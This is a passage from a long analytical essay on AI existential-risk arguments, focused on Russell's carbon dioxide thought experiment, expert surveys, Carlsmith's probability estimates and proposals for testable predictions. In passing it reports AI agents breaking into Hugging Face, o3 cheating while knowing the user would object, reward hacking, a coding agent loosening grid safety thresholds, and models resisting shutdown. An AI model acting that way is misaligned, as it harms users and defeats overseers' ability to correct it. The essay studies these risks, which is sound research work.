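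People who have studied the same events disagree about how reassuring this is. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last one people get. Someone with Pinker's outlook could reply that engineering has always become safer through warning shots, and that the agents lost their access within days. The incident alone is not enough to determine whether anyone should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

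The record also includes only the failures that people noticed. This biases it towards clumsy and harmless cases, because subtle cheating is harder to spot, and perhaps towards dramatic ones, because people rarely write reports about systems that behave as intended. More importantly, the record contains almost no evidence about what these agents would do if scoring well required something far worse than a break-in. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave that question out of the investigation.

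## Whether the examples are forecasts or illustrations

Nobody has observed a machine choosing between a good score and human survival, so discussions of that choice rely on invented cases. An invented case can be a counterexample, an illustration of a mechanism, a conditional claim or a forecast. People have used the carbon dioxide example in all four ways, and different evidence would refute each use.

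| Use | What the carbon dioxide example then claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | A machine can get better at a sensible-sounding task while people become worse off | A proof that no such machine is possible |
| Picture of a mechanism | The four steps can combine in this way to cause great harm | Evidence that the harm in the story comes from something else |
| Conditional claim | If people build this system and give it this target, everyone dies | A system that fits the description and spares people |
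| Forecast | A system like this will kill everyone, with some probability, by some date | A poor record over many such forecasts |

The story can serve as a counterexample to the belief that better optimisation is always better, and for that it only has to be possible. It can refute the claim that a cleverer machine must be more useful, but not the claim that it usually will be. The recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is a counterexample in which nobody dies, since its score keeps rising while the value to people falls from 20 to 14.1. Loosemore called such scenarios logically incoherent, and if he had been right about machines whose objective is a formula, the story could not have served as a counterexample.

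An illustration can be useful even if parts of it are wrong. The London Underground map distorts most distances but shows the stations in the right order. The carbon dioxide example is misleading in its emphasis. It seems to illustrate what happens when an objective leaves something out, but once carbon capture is possible, it depends more on people losing the ability to correct the system.

The strength of the conditional claim depends on what its condition includes. If the condition includes a target that can be met only by removing people, the power to remove them, and no concern for them, the deaths follow, but only because we have assumed nearly everything in dispute. The claim is much stronger if the condition includes only a superintelligent system with the job of restoring preindustrial carbon dioxide levels. But it is then false as stated, because such a system could do the job by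 capturing the carbon, without killing anyone.

Nobody seems to have made the forecast in full. It would need a probability and a date, such as a 5% chance that a climate system kills everyone by 2060. If that didn't happen, the forecast wouldn't be refuted, because the forecaster thought there was a 95% chance it wouldn't. We would have to score her on many similar forecasts, and nobody would be alive to score this one if it came true.

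### What Russell and Mitchell wrote

Russell moves between these uses. In the *New York Times* article, he presents his carbon dioxide example as a "What if" question, so he asserts nothing, and he introduces it by writing that a superintelligent algorithm "could" have far worse effects than social media. A few paragraphs earlier, he writes that if people put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than they are, "we lose". This conditional claim has no "could", and it covers every wrong objective, however slight the error. His 2014 comment that omitted variables "often" go to extremes is easier to defend.

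The article ends with a bus driver, carrying all of humanity, who admits that he is driving towards a cliff as fast as he can but assures his passengers that the bus will run out of fuel first. Russell is mocking people who think superintelligence will never arrive. In the analogy, it is uncertain whether the bus will reach the cliff, but clear what happens if it does.

In the 2022 essay, Russell calls a machine takeover "almost inevitable" under the standard model, then writes in the same paragraph that people "may" lose control altogether. He gives no date, and he endorses a remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that success might take from five to 500 years.

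These passages mostly make a conditional claim, and a nearly certain one. They come close to a forecast when Russell adds that the momentum towards general-purpose AI "appears unstoppable" and that almost all current systems follow the standard model, since both points make the condition seem likely to be met. But he wants the field to abandon the standard model, so he hopes the forecast will turn out false. If it does because the field changed course, the conditional claim will not have been wrong.

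Mitchell reads the example as a prediction. Her main criticism begins "The problem with such forecasts", and she concludes that speculations of this kind "cannot serve as a basis" for policy. Yet by her own account, Russell and Bostrom argue that even a small probability of superintelligent machines in the foreseeable future is reason enough to start preparing. They are not forecasting that the machines will arrive, let alone that one of them will control the climate. Mitchell herself forecasts that generally intelligent machines are many decades, if not centuries, away.

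Mitchell's conclusion about policy also needs qualifying, because governments routinely act on conditional claims. A building code in an earthquake zone relies on the claim that a certain kind of wall will fall if the ground shakes hard enough. But the officials who wrote the code also needed some idea of how often the ground shakes to decide whether stronger walls were worth the cost, so Mitchell is right that an invented case cannot settle policy alone.

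### Why a detailed story is less likely

Each extra detail makes a story less probable, because more things have to be true at once, but it can make the story feel more probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

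The carbon dioxide example could mislead people in the same way. A person may have no idea how likely a machine is to kill everyone. If she then hears that a machine might do it to stop carbon emissions, the danger may feel more real because she can picture a motive. Yet that story covers only a tiny share of the ways a machine might kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, accept this point about their own story. The middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells how a fictional AI called Sable causes human extinction. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they write that the story "isn't a prediction", and that a few choices, each plausible on its own, are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they add that a realistic story would be harder to believe because it would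 be full of odd details irrelevant to the plot. They call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

Proponents defend the conclusion by arguing that many unlikely scenarios lead to the same outcome. Suppose there were 200 mutually exclusive scenarios like the carbon dioxide example, each with a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance of one of them happening would be 20%, even though any particular one would almost certainly not happen.

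Adding more stories answers doubts about the details, but not about something all the stories share. All 200 need a powerful system that is indifferent to people. A critic who thinks there is only a 2% chance that anyone will ever build one can't consistently give the whole list more than 2%, however long it gets. Extra stories that repeat the same doubtful step therefore give her little reason to change her mind, though Yudkowsky and Soares may well be right to suggest that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing than one.

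### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence with the chess program Stockfish 17 to explain how an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Predicting Stockfish's exact moves would require being at least as good at chess, but anybody can predict that it will beat them. An opponent surprised by one of its moves should conclude that he has missed something about the position. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that as a machine gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve the outcome it is aiming for.

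In the carbon dioxide example, this reasoning supports the prediction that the concentration will reach 280 ppm, but not that anyone will die. In chess, one player's win is the other's loss, so predicting the winner also predicts the loser. No such rule connects a climate target to human deaths. Whether people survive depends on the route the system takes, which the analogy implies we can't foresee. A defender therefore needs a separate argument that most of the best routes harm people, which the step about extremes is meant to supply. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue separately that powerful systems will acquire alien goals and kill people as a side effect of pursuing them.

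The two sides in chess also start with equal pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* roughly estimates how much that matters. A pawn is worth about 200 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players. Without its queen, AlphaZero would drop from about 3,500 points to around 1,500, and a grandmaster at 2,500 should beat it easily. By the usual formula, AlphaZero would score about one point every 300 games. The estimate extrapolates from one pawn to a queen, so the real handicap may be quite different.

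A climate system that starts with a carbon-capture budget and no army is like a chess player who starts with fewer pieces than the opponent. Enough intelligence might make up for that disadvantage, but the fact that a stronger player predictably wins an even game is not evidence that it would.

### Nothing to count and no date

People can also predict Stockfish's win because chess programs have beaten many people before. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. An insurer who can't say which houses will burn down next year can still estimate roughly how many will from the number that burned down last year. Nobody has such a record for superintelligent climate systems. Yudkowsky concedes the general point in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, where he writes that if he had seen what happened on "a hundred planets in roughly our situation", he would be talking about those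 planets instead.

One can use a reference class, but the choice of class largely determines the answer. Pinker compares AI to cars and factories, which became much safer as people learned from accidents. Someone else might compare it to the arrival of people on islands with large flightless birds, after which the dodo and the moa went extinct. Much of the argument is about whether a very capable machine is more like a car or a new species, so neither comparison can settle it.

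Yudkowsky advises asking whether a possibility "is allowed to happen" or "prohibited", and picturing several futures instead of one. That is sensible, but it mostly shows what could happen, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

The lack of a record also makes confident denial risky. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good example to use against dogmatic sceptics, but it is a single example, and many inventions that experts expected never came.

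A forecast without a date is also hard to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company called Mechanize that aims to automate work, object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables in place of evidence, and that its theory makes no testable predictions about systems short of superintelligence. They point out that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could, as a matter of logic, be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. They argue that the idea that today's friendly chatbots are hiding murderous goals needs such evidence too.

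The complaint has some force. Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways their story could have begun, including a sudden breakthrough, a stall lasting years, and slow progress in which people patch each problem until one day the machines can win. A view compatible with all of these beginnings rules out very little before that day. But if a critic expects the same events up to then, her reassurance is also untested, because no earlier observation could decide between the two views.

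The argument from misspecified objectives does better as a prediction, because two of its steps have testable consequences for ordinary systems. If strong optimisation leads to extremes, more capable systems optimising the same faulty score should often produce worse results for people, and Pan and colleagues found this in five of their nine cases. If a system can predict people's objections and still be indifferent to them, some systems should cheat while correctly reporting that the user would object, as o3 did. Either result could have gone against the argument. Barnett and colleagues themselves count reward hacking among the most plausible risks, because it has already happened. Nobody has tested the step from such failures to everyone's death.

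The size of that jump is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will get one try, because a safety method must work on the first system able to kill everyone, and nobody can test it on such a system beforehand. Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off, but it can't easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, where people can watch for problems and fix them.

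If they are right about this, researchers could turn the carbon dioxide example into a proper prediction. They could put models of increasing ability in charge of a simulated capture programme, where one available plan reaches 280 ppm sooner by cutting off a town's heating, and record how often each model chooses that plan. The story would gain support if the rate rose with ability and lose it if the rate fell to zero. The results would still need careful interpretation, because a capable model might recognise the simulation and behave well for that reason.

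### From possible to probable

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002) that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in a vivid form. He holds that one can always rebuild them as arguments from stated or unstated assumptions. A real experiment involves watching what the world does, so merely imagining what it would do, Norton writes, "would seem futile". On his account, thought experiments can still tell us about the world, but only by drawing on what we already know of it.

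The carbon dioxide example is easy to rebuild:

1. The system carries out whichever available plan scores best.
2. Only the distance from 280 ppm affects the score.
3. Removing people scores better than any other available plan.
4. Nobody stops the system.
5. Therefore the system removes people.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. In Russell's version of the story, premise 3 is false because carbon capture does at least as well. Premise 2 is doubtful for a system that learned from human writing. The example also contains no probabilities. Showing that each premise could be true doesn't show that any of them is likely, or even that they could all be true together.

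Norton also discusses pairs of thought experiments that reach contradictory results, so at least one in each pair must contain a mistake. Russell's example has an obvious counterpart in which the same agency gives a system the same target, but the system infers that the agency wants a good climate for people to live in, and builds capture plants. The two stories contradict each other if they are forecasts of what the first such system will do, but they can both be true as conditional claims, because they describe machines that choose in different ways, one by a formula and the other by interpreting the request. To choose between the forecasts, one has to find out which kind of machine people will build, and imagining either in more detail won't help.

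Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write a detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, the AI in such stories is either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful because it reveals the reader's assumptions. But failing to imagine a good ending is no better evidence of what will happen than imagining a bad one.

Some philosophers think Norton concedes too little. Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, argues that a few thought experiments give us knowledge of nature that doesn't depend on observation. The standard example is Galileo's. If heavy stones fall faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the pair should also fall faster because it is heavier than either stone. The old theory therefore contradicts itself, which we can discover without an experiment.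 Even if Brown is right about Galileo, this doesn't support the carbon dioxide example as a forecast, because a climate system that leaves people alone involves no contradiction.

Another defence of invented cases is that engineers study failures without predicting them. Nuclear engineers who analyse meltdowns aren't claiming that a particular reactor will melt down. Russell and Dafoe use the same example for a different purpose. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions about AI often ignore its benefits, and they reply that an engineer can study meltdowns without forgetting about cheap electricity. They also dispute his reading of a survey in which most of the researchers he asked said superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Etzioni concluded that they saw no threat in the foreseeable future. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and he and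 Dafoe point out that by Etzioni's reasoning people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

The comparison with engineers justifies studying cases like the carbon dioxide example, but it also sets a standard for them. An engineer analysing a meltdown knows how the fuel behaves when cooling fails, models the failure of a real pump with a maintenance record, and excludes any sequence of events that is physically impossible. She would want the carbon dioxide example revised, because the plan in it doesn't reach its own target. Marklund and colleagues' coding agent, which loosens the safety thresholds on an energy grid to reduce recorded outages, is closer to what she would accept.

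### What the story adds to the bare argument

On Norton's view, the example adds no evidence to the argument it illustrates. It may still help people understand the argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such stories intuition pumps. In *Intuition Pumps*, he remarks that the great and influential work in philosophy, such as Plato's cave, has been "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". In an interview with Big Think, he compared intuition pumps to Aesop's fables, because they have a moral and make the audience feel that it must be right. He thought they were especially valuable when people are confused about what the right questions are.

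The carbon dioxide example is useful in this way. Russell's article begins by rejecting the Hollywood plot in which a robot becomes conscious and decides to hate people. A reader who has that plot in mind will ask whether machines can have feelings. The machine in the example has no feelings and is given a worthwhile task, so the reader starts to ask what exactly that task is. The remark about *n* variables and an objective that depends on *k* of them raises the same question, but most newspaper readers would not have followed it.

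People may agree with a fable before they have examined its premises. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes the remedy Dennett took from Hofstadter, which is to treat the story as a tool with many settings and "turn all the knobs", to see whether people still react the same way when the details change.

If the system's job were to restore the ozone layer instead, the objective would omit people just as completely. But people now emit little of what damages ozone, so removing them would gain almost nothing, and the story would not be persuasive. The original story is therefore persuasive partly because people cause the pollution, which the general argument doesn't require.

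If a team of human engineers were given the original job with the same one-line instruction, nobody would expect them to kill everyone, because they would bring their own concern for people to the task. The story therefore depends on the assumption that a machine would have no such concern, but it gives no reason to think so. The danger also depends on the machine's powers, because if it could only print its plans, someone would read "remove all people" and report a bug.

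Whoever writes an example also chooses how bad the outcome is. A system that meets its target by making fuel so expensive that poor families can't heat their homes is much more believable than one that kills everyone, but also much less alarming. People who want to warn the public have a reason to choose the more alarming version.

That choice invites the worry that *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* raises about the paperclip maker, which is that an easily dismissed story discredits the wider risk. A reader who learns that removing people wouldn't bring carbon dioxide back to 280 ppm may reject Russell's whole argument. This would be a logical mistake, since a general claim can be true even if an example of it is bad. Yudkowsky and Soares write of their own book that the arguments "are what ultimately carry the case", not the details of the story. But people who use a story to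 persuade readers can hardly complain if those readers change their minds when the story turns out to be wrong. Since July 2026 they have also had a real case to use, the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody and is much less memorable, but which critics can't dismiss as impossible.

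## Attempts to put probabilities on the argument

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed machine-learning researchers about Russell's argument. It quotes his short statement from Edge, then asks whether the argument "points at an important problem".

### What researchers made of Russell's passage

Each survey went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) drew replies from 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016, a 21% response rate. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 replies, a 17% response rate. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two and had 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate.

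| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 14% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 24% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 37% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in 2023, 41% of respondents called the problem very important and 13% put it among the most important in the field. The other 46% chose one of the three lower answers. The combined share for the top two answers was 39% in 2016, 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023.

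Each researcher saw only a random selection of questions, so fewer people answered this question than took the survey. A neighbouring question about safety research had 167 answers in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. If similar numbers answered the question about Russell, the small drop after 2022 could be due to chance, but the rise since 2016 is too large to be.

Respondents also rated how hard the problem was and how valuable it was to work on now, compared with other problems in AI. In both 2022 and 2023, 57% thought it harder than other problems. But in 2022 only 27% thought it more valuable to work on now, while 40% thought it less valuable. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) found that only a third of researchers thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems, compared with 60% in 2022.

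These answers are consistent if researchers think the problem is real but distant. In 2022 their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later that date was 2047. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on a further survey from 2024, and its subtitle sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

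### Why "important" is not a probability

A researcher who thinks Russell's problem has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe would probably call it very important. A researcher who puts the chance at 1%, and considers that far too high for something so bad, might also call it very important. An engineer who expects no catastrophe might give the same answer because she is tired of recommender systems that optimise for clicks. The question specifies no date or amount of harm, so nobody can derive a forecast from the answers.

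The passage also covers only part of the full argument. It describes how an objective can leave out things people care about and how an optimiser can push those things to extremes, and it mentions the instrumental subgoals that could make a system hard to correct. It leaves out the claim that a system might understand people's objections and be unmoved by them. The worst outcome it describes is a "highly undesirable" solution, a phrase that could also apply to harms as minor as a bad news feed.

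In 2023 the researchers also rated their concern about eleven scenarios. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are "not set right", which is close to the argument's conclusion, ranked seventh, behind scenarios such as false information and authoritarian control. Grace and colleagues point out that people may worry about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, so this ranking doesn't give a probability either.

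All three surveys also asked researchers how likely it was that machines able to do every task better than people would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% each time, but in 2022 a quarter of respondents answered 0% and 48% answered 10% or more.

In the 2023 survey, the question closest to Russell's argument was how likely it was that people's inability to control future AI systems would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The 661 researchers who answered it gave estimates with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint). Another 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause the same outcome in any way, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

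These answers are the wrong way round, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts had found the same reversal in 2022, with roughly 150 people in each group, and suggested that it might be noise or that the more specific story might seem more believable. Noise is a less likely explanation now that the reversal has appeared again in much larger groups. The researchers who answered may have made the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, in which case part of the 10% comes from the wording of the question.

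### Objections to the wording and the sample

A January 2024 Scientific American article, "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", reported criticism of how the 2023 survey framed its questions and whom it reached.

The survey's own results support the criticism that answers depend on framing. Researchers who were asked how many years it would take for machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task gave a combined answer of 17 years. Others were asked for the probability by fixed dates, and their answers put the even chance 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether they first saw the odds of other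 rare events.

Grace and colleagues accept that even the combined answers may be a poor guide when small changes in wording affect them so much, but argue that in other fields the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but if a question's wording pushes everyone's answer upwards, a larger sample will only give a more precise estimate of the inflated answer.

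Their answer to the criticism of sampling is better. With a response rate of 15%, the sample could in principle be badly unrepresentative. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower chance, the true share would be only about 6%.

Grace and colleagues have evidence against such an extreme bias. They described the topic in their invitations only as the future of AI progress, and they offered $50 or a similar reward for taking part. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, so the survey did not mainly attract enthusiasts. The researchers also compared 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. People in industry and highly cited authors were less likely to reply, but among those who did reply, views on extremely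 bad outcomes varied little with where they worked or how senior they were.

People who had thought more about the issue gave a median estimate of 9% for extinction or a similar loss of power, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. That could mean the danger becomes clearer on reflection, or that worried people think about it more.

### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to estimate each step of the argument separately. Write O for omission, E for extremes, I for indifference and L for loss of correction. The chance that all four hold in the same system is

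P(O) × P(E, given O) × P(I, given O and E) × P(L, given O, E and I)

If each of these steps has a probability of 0.8, the product of the probabilities is about 0.41, so someone who finds every step fairly likely should still think the argument is somewhat more likely to fail than to hold. If each has a probability of 0.5, the product is about 0.06.

The word "given" matters a great deal. Suppose half of all projects are careless and half are careful. In a careless project each step holds with probability 0.9, and in a careful one with probability 0.1. Taken alone, each step then has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying these four figures gives 0.06 again. But the chance that all four hold together is

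(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.33

which is more than five times as high. When the first three steps hold, the project is almost certainly a careless one, so the fourth probably holds too.

One step can also make another less likely. If strong optimisation causes blatant but harmless failures early on, people may tighten their control before systems become dangerous, so extremes and loss of correction would occur together less often. If we don't know how the steps are connected, four steps that each have a probability of 0.8 taken alone could all hold with any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. For four steps at 0.5, the range is from 0 to 0.5.

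The argument is conditional on somebody building a very capable optimiser with a misspecified objective, so the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how likely that is. If there is a 30% chance of it by some date, 0.41 becomes 0.12. But people may build many such systems. If ten independent systems each had a 6% chance of satisfying all four steps, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them did. Real systems are not independent, because developers share methods and therefore mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower.

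### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power in ways people did not intend would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

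| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand strategy | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
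| This grows until people permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's third premise overlaps heavily with omission and indifference, and his fifth is close to loss of correction. But his estimate isn't an estimate of Russell's argument, because it also includes systems that seek power for reasons unrelated to a misspecified objective. The total is quite sensitive to the figures in the middle of the table. Raising both 40% figures to 60% increases it from 5% to 12%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

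Yudkowsky objects to estimates built from many stages, which he says commit the "multiple-stage fallacy". His standard example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. Trump's win doesn't by itself show that 2% was wrong, but the method was flawed. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles has turned out much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

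People are also reluctant to call any step nearly certain. The omission step, for example, is close to certain for any system that acts in the world at large. Giving all four steps a cautious 50% produces a total of about 6%, while raising omission alone to 100% produces 12.5%. Splitting a claim into enough steps and giving each a cautious probability can make almost any claim look unlikely.

This is a good warning about choosing the numbers, but it isn't an objection to multiplication. Carlsmith states his probabilities conditionally, as the method requires, though it is hard to tell whether anyone can judge the fifth premise as if the first four were true. A list of premises can also make the total too high by leaving out a step. Russell's argument, for instance, depends on the machine getting the means to act. If the chance of that is 50% given everything else, adding the step halves the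 total.

### Counting the ways to survive

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from survival instead, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They consider an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if one of the premises is false, which could happen in four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
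- People ban the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the chance of destruction is again a product of four numbers. It is about 6% if each story has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, and about 66% if each has a 90% chance.

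The arithmetic is the same as for the four steps, but listing reasons for hope may lead people to choose different numbers. Someone who would hesitate to give a premise about disaster a 90% chance may readily give a hopeful story a 10% chance, although the two are equivalent. The stories also depend on each other, since people are less likely to detect a system's dangerous goals in time if it hides them well. If the list leaves out ways to survive, such as a long economic collapse that ends AI research without a ban, the product overstates the danger.

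Russell's argument bears mainly on the last two stories, because it gives reasons to doubt that the systems will have safe goals and that people will be able to disable them. It doesn't address whether science will stall or governments will impose a ban, so its defenders need separate evidence about those.

### Forecasters and experts

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. One group consisted of superforecasters, people with excellent records on forecasting questions that resolve within a few years. Grace and colleagues report the median answers.

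| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of the AI experts' median, though the two groups' intervals overlap slightly. It isn't obvious which group to believe. Superforecasters have shown that they can judge probabilities, but on questions with short deadlines and many similar cases. AI experts know the technology better, but may have chosen to work on its dangers because they were already worried.

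The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried to find out why people disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussion.

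The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. They disagreed far less about the next thousand years, over which the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the sceptics 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon serious harm would come and what form it would take.

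The institute's more recent work suggests that slower expected progress does not explain forecasters' scepticism. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, it asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These were not the same people as in the 2022 tournament, but the result shows that superforecasters can expect faster progress than experts do. If they still think catastrophe unlikely, they must doubt some other step in the argument.

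Even professional forecasting projects can misreport another quantity as a probability. *Introducing LEAP*, which describes the institute's expert panel, at first presented a figure of 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead estimated the share of panel members who would say that progress had been rapid. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to misjudge it, would have answered about 25%. The institute corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the mistake.

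### Predictions that could be scored soon

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but the steps of the argument imply smaller predictions that researchers could test within a year or two.

| Step | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | After developers repair a flawed objective, stronger models keep finding new flaws in it | The number of new flaws falls to zero and stays there as models improve |
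| Extremes | With the same flawed reward and the same oversight, more capable models cheat more, and true results get worse | Cheating falls, or true results improve, as capability rises |
| Indifference | Models go on cheating in cases where they correctly report that the user would object | Cheating disappears once a model recognises the objection |
| Loss of correction | Models with a long job resist permanent shutdown more than a short pause | They accept both equally often, even when resistance looks likely to succeed |

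Testing the prediction about extremes requires holding oversight fixed, because developers usually improve a model and its monitoring together, and a fall in recorded cheating could come from either. To separate the two, researchers could run a weaker and a stronger model on the same 20 flawed tasks under the same monitoring system, and count the tasks on which the stronger model cheats more. If capability made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of the stronger model cheating more on at least 15 of them.

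They would also have to estimate how much cheating they missed. METR found three cheats with one detection method and four with another, including two found by both, for a total of five. They could estimate the true total from this overlap, as biologists do for animal populations. If the two methods work independently, the estimate is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, one more than METR found. This is very rough with so few cases, and a cheat well hidden from one method may also be well hidden from the other, which would make the estimate too low.

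The prediction about correction follows from the climate system, which would lose very little from a week's pause and a great deal from a permanent shutdown. Researchers could test it by giving a model a simulated job, telling it partway through that it faces either a pause or a permanent stop, and recording how often it interferes. They should also vary how much of the job is left. If models resist only because conflicting instructions confuse them, as may have happened in Schlatter's tests, the amount of work left should have little effect on how often they interfere.

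Both sides would have to write down their forecasts beforehand. Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a defender of the argument gives an 80% chance that the next model will cheat more on the fixed tasks, and a critic gives 30%. If the model cheats more, the defender scores 0.04 and the critic 0.49. If it doesn't, the defender scores 0.64 and the critic 0.09. One model would prove little, but after twenty the difference in their average scores would be informative.

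They would also need to agree on how to count an ambiguous result. For example, a forecast of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could have been right under one of METR's rules for counting cheating and badly wrong under another.

Results like these should shift people's estimates, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12%, then sees a result that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to about 0.24%. She would need about eight independent results of that strength, all in the same direction, to reach the concerned group's estimate of 20%.
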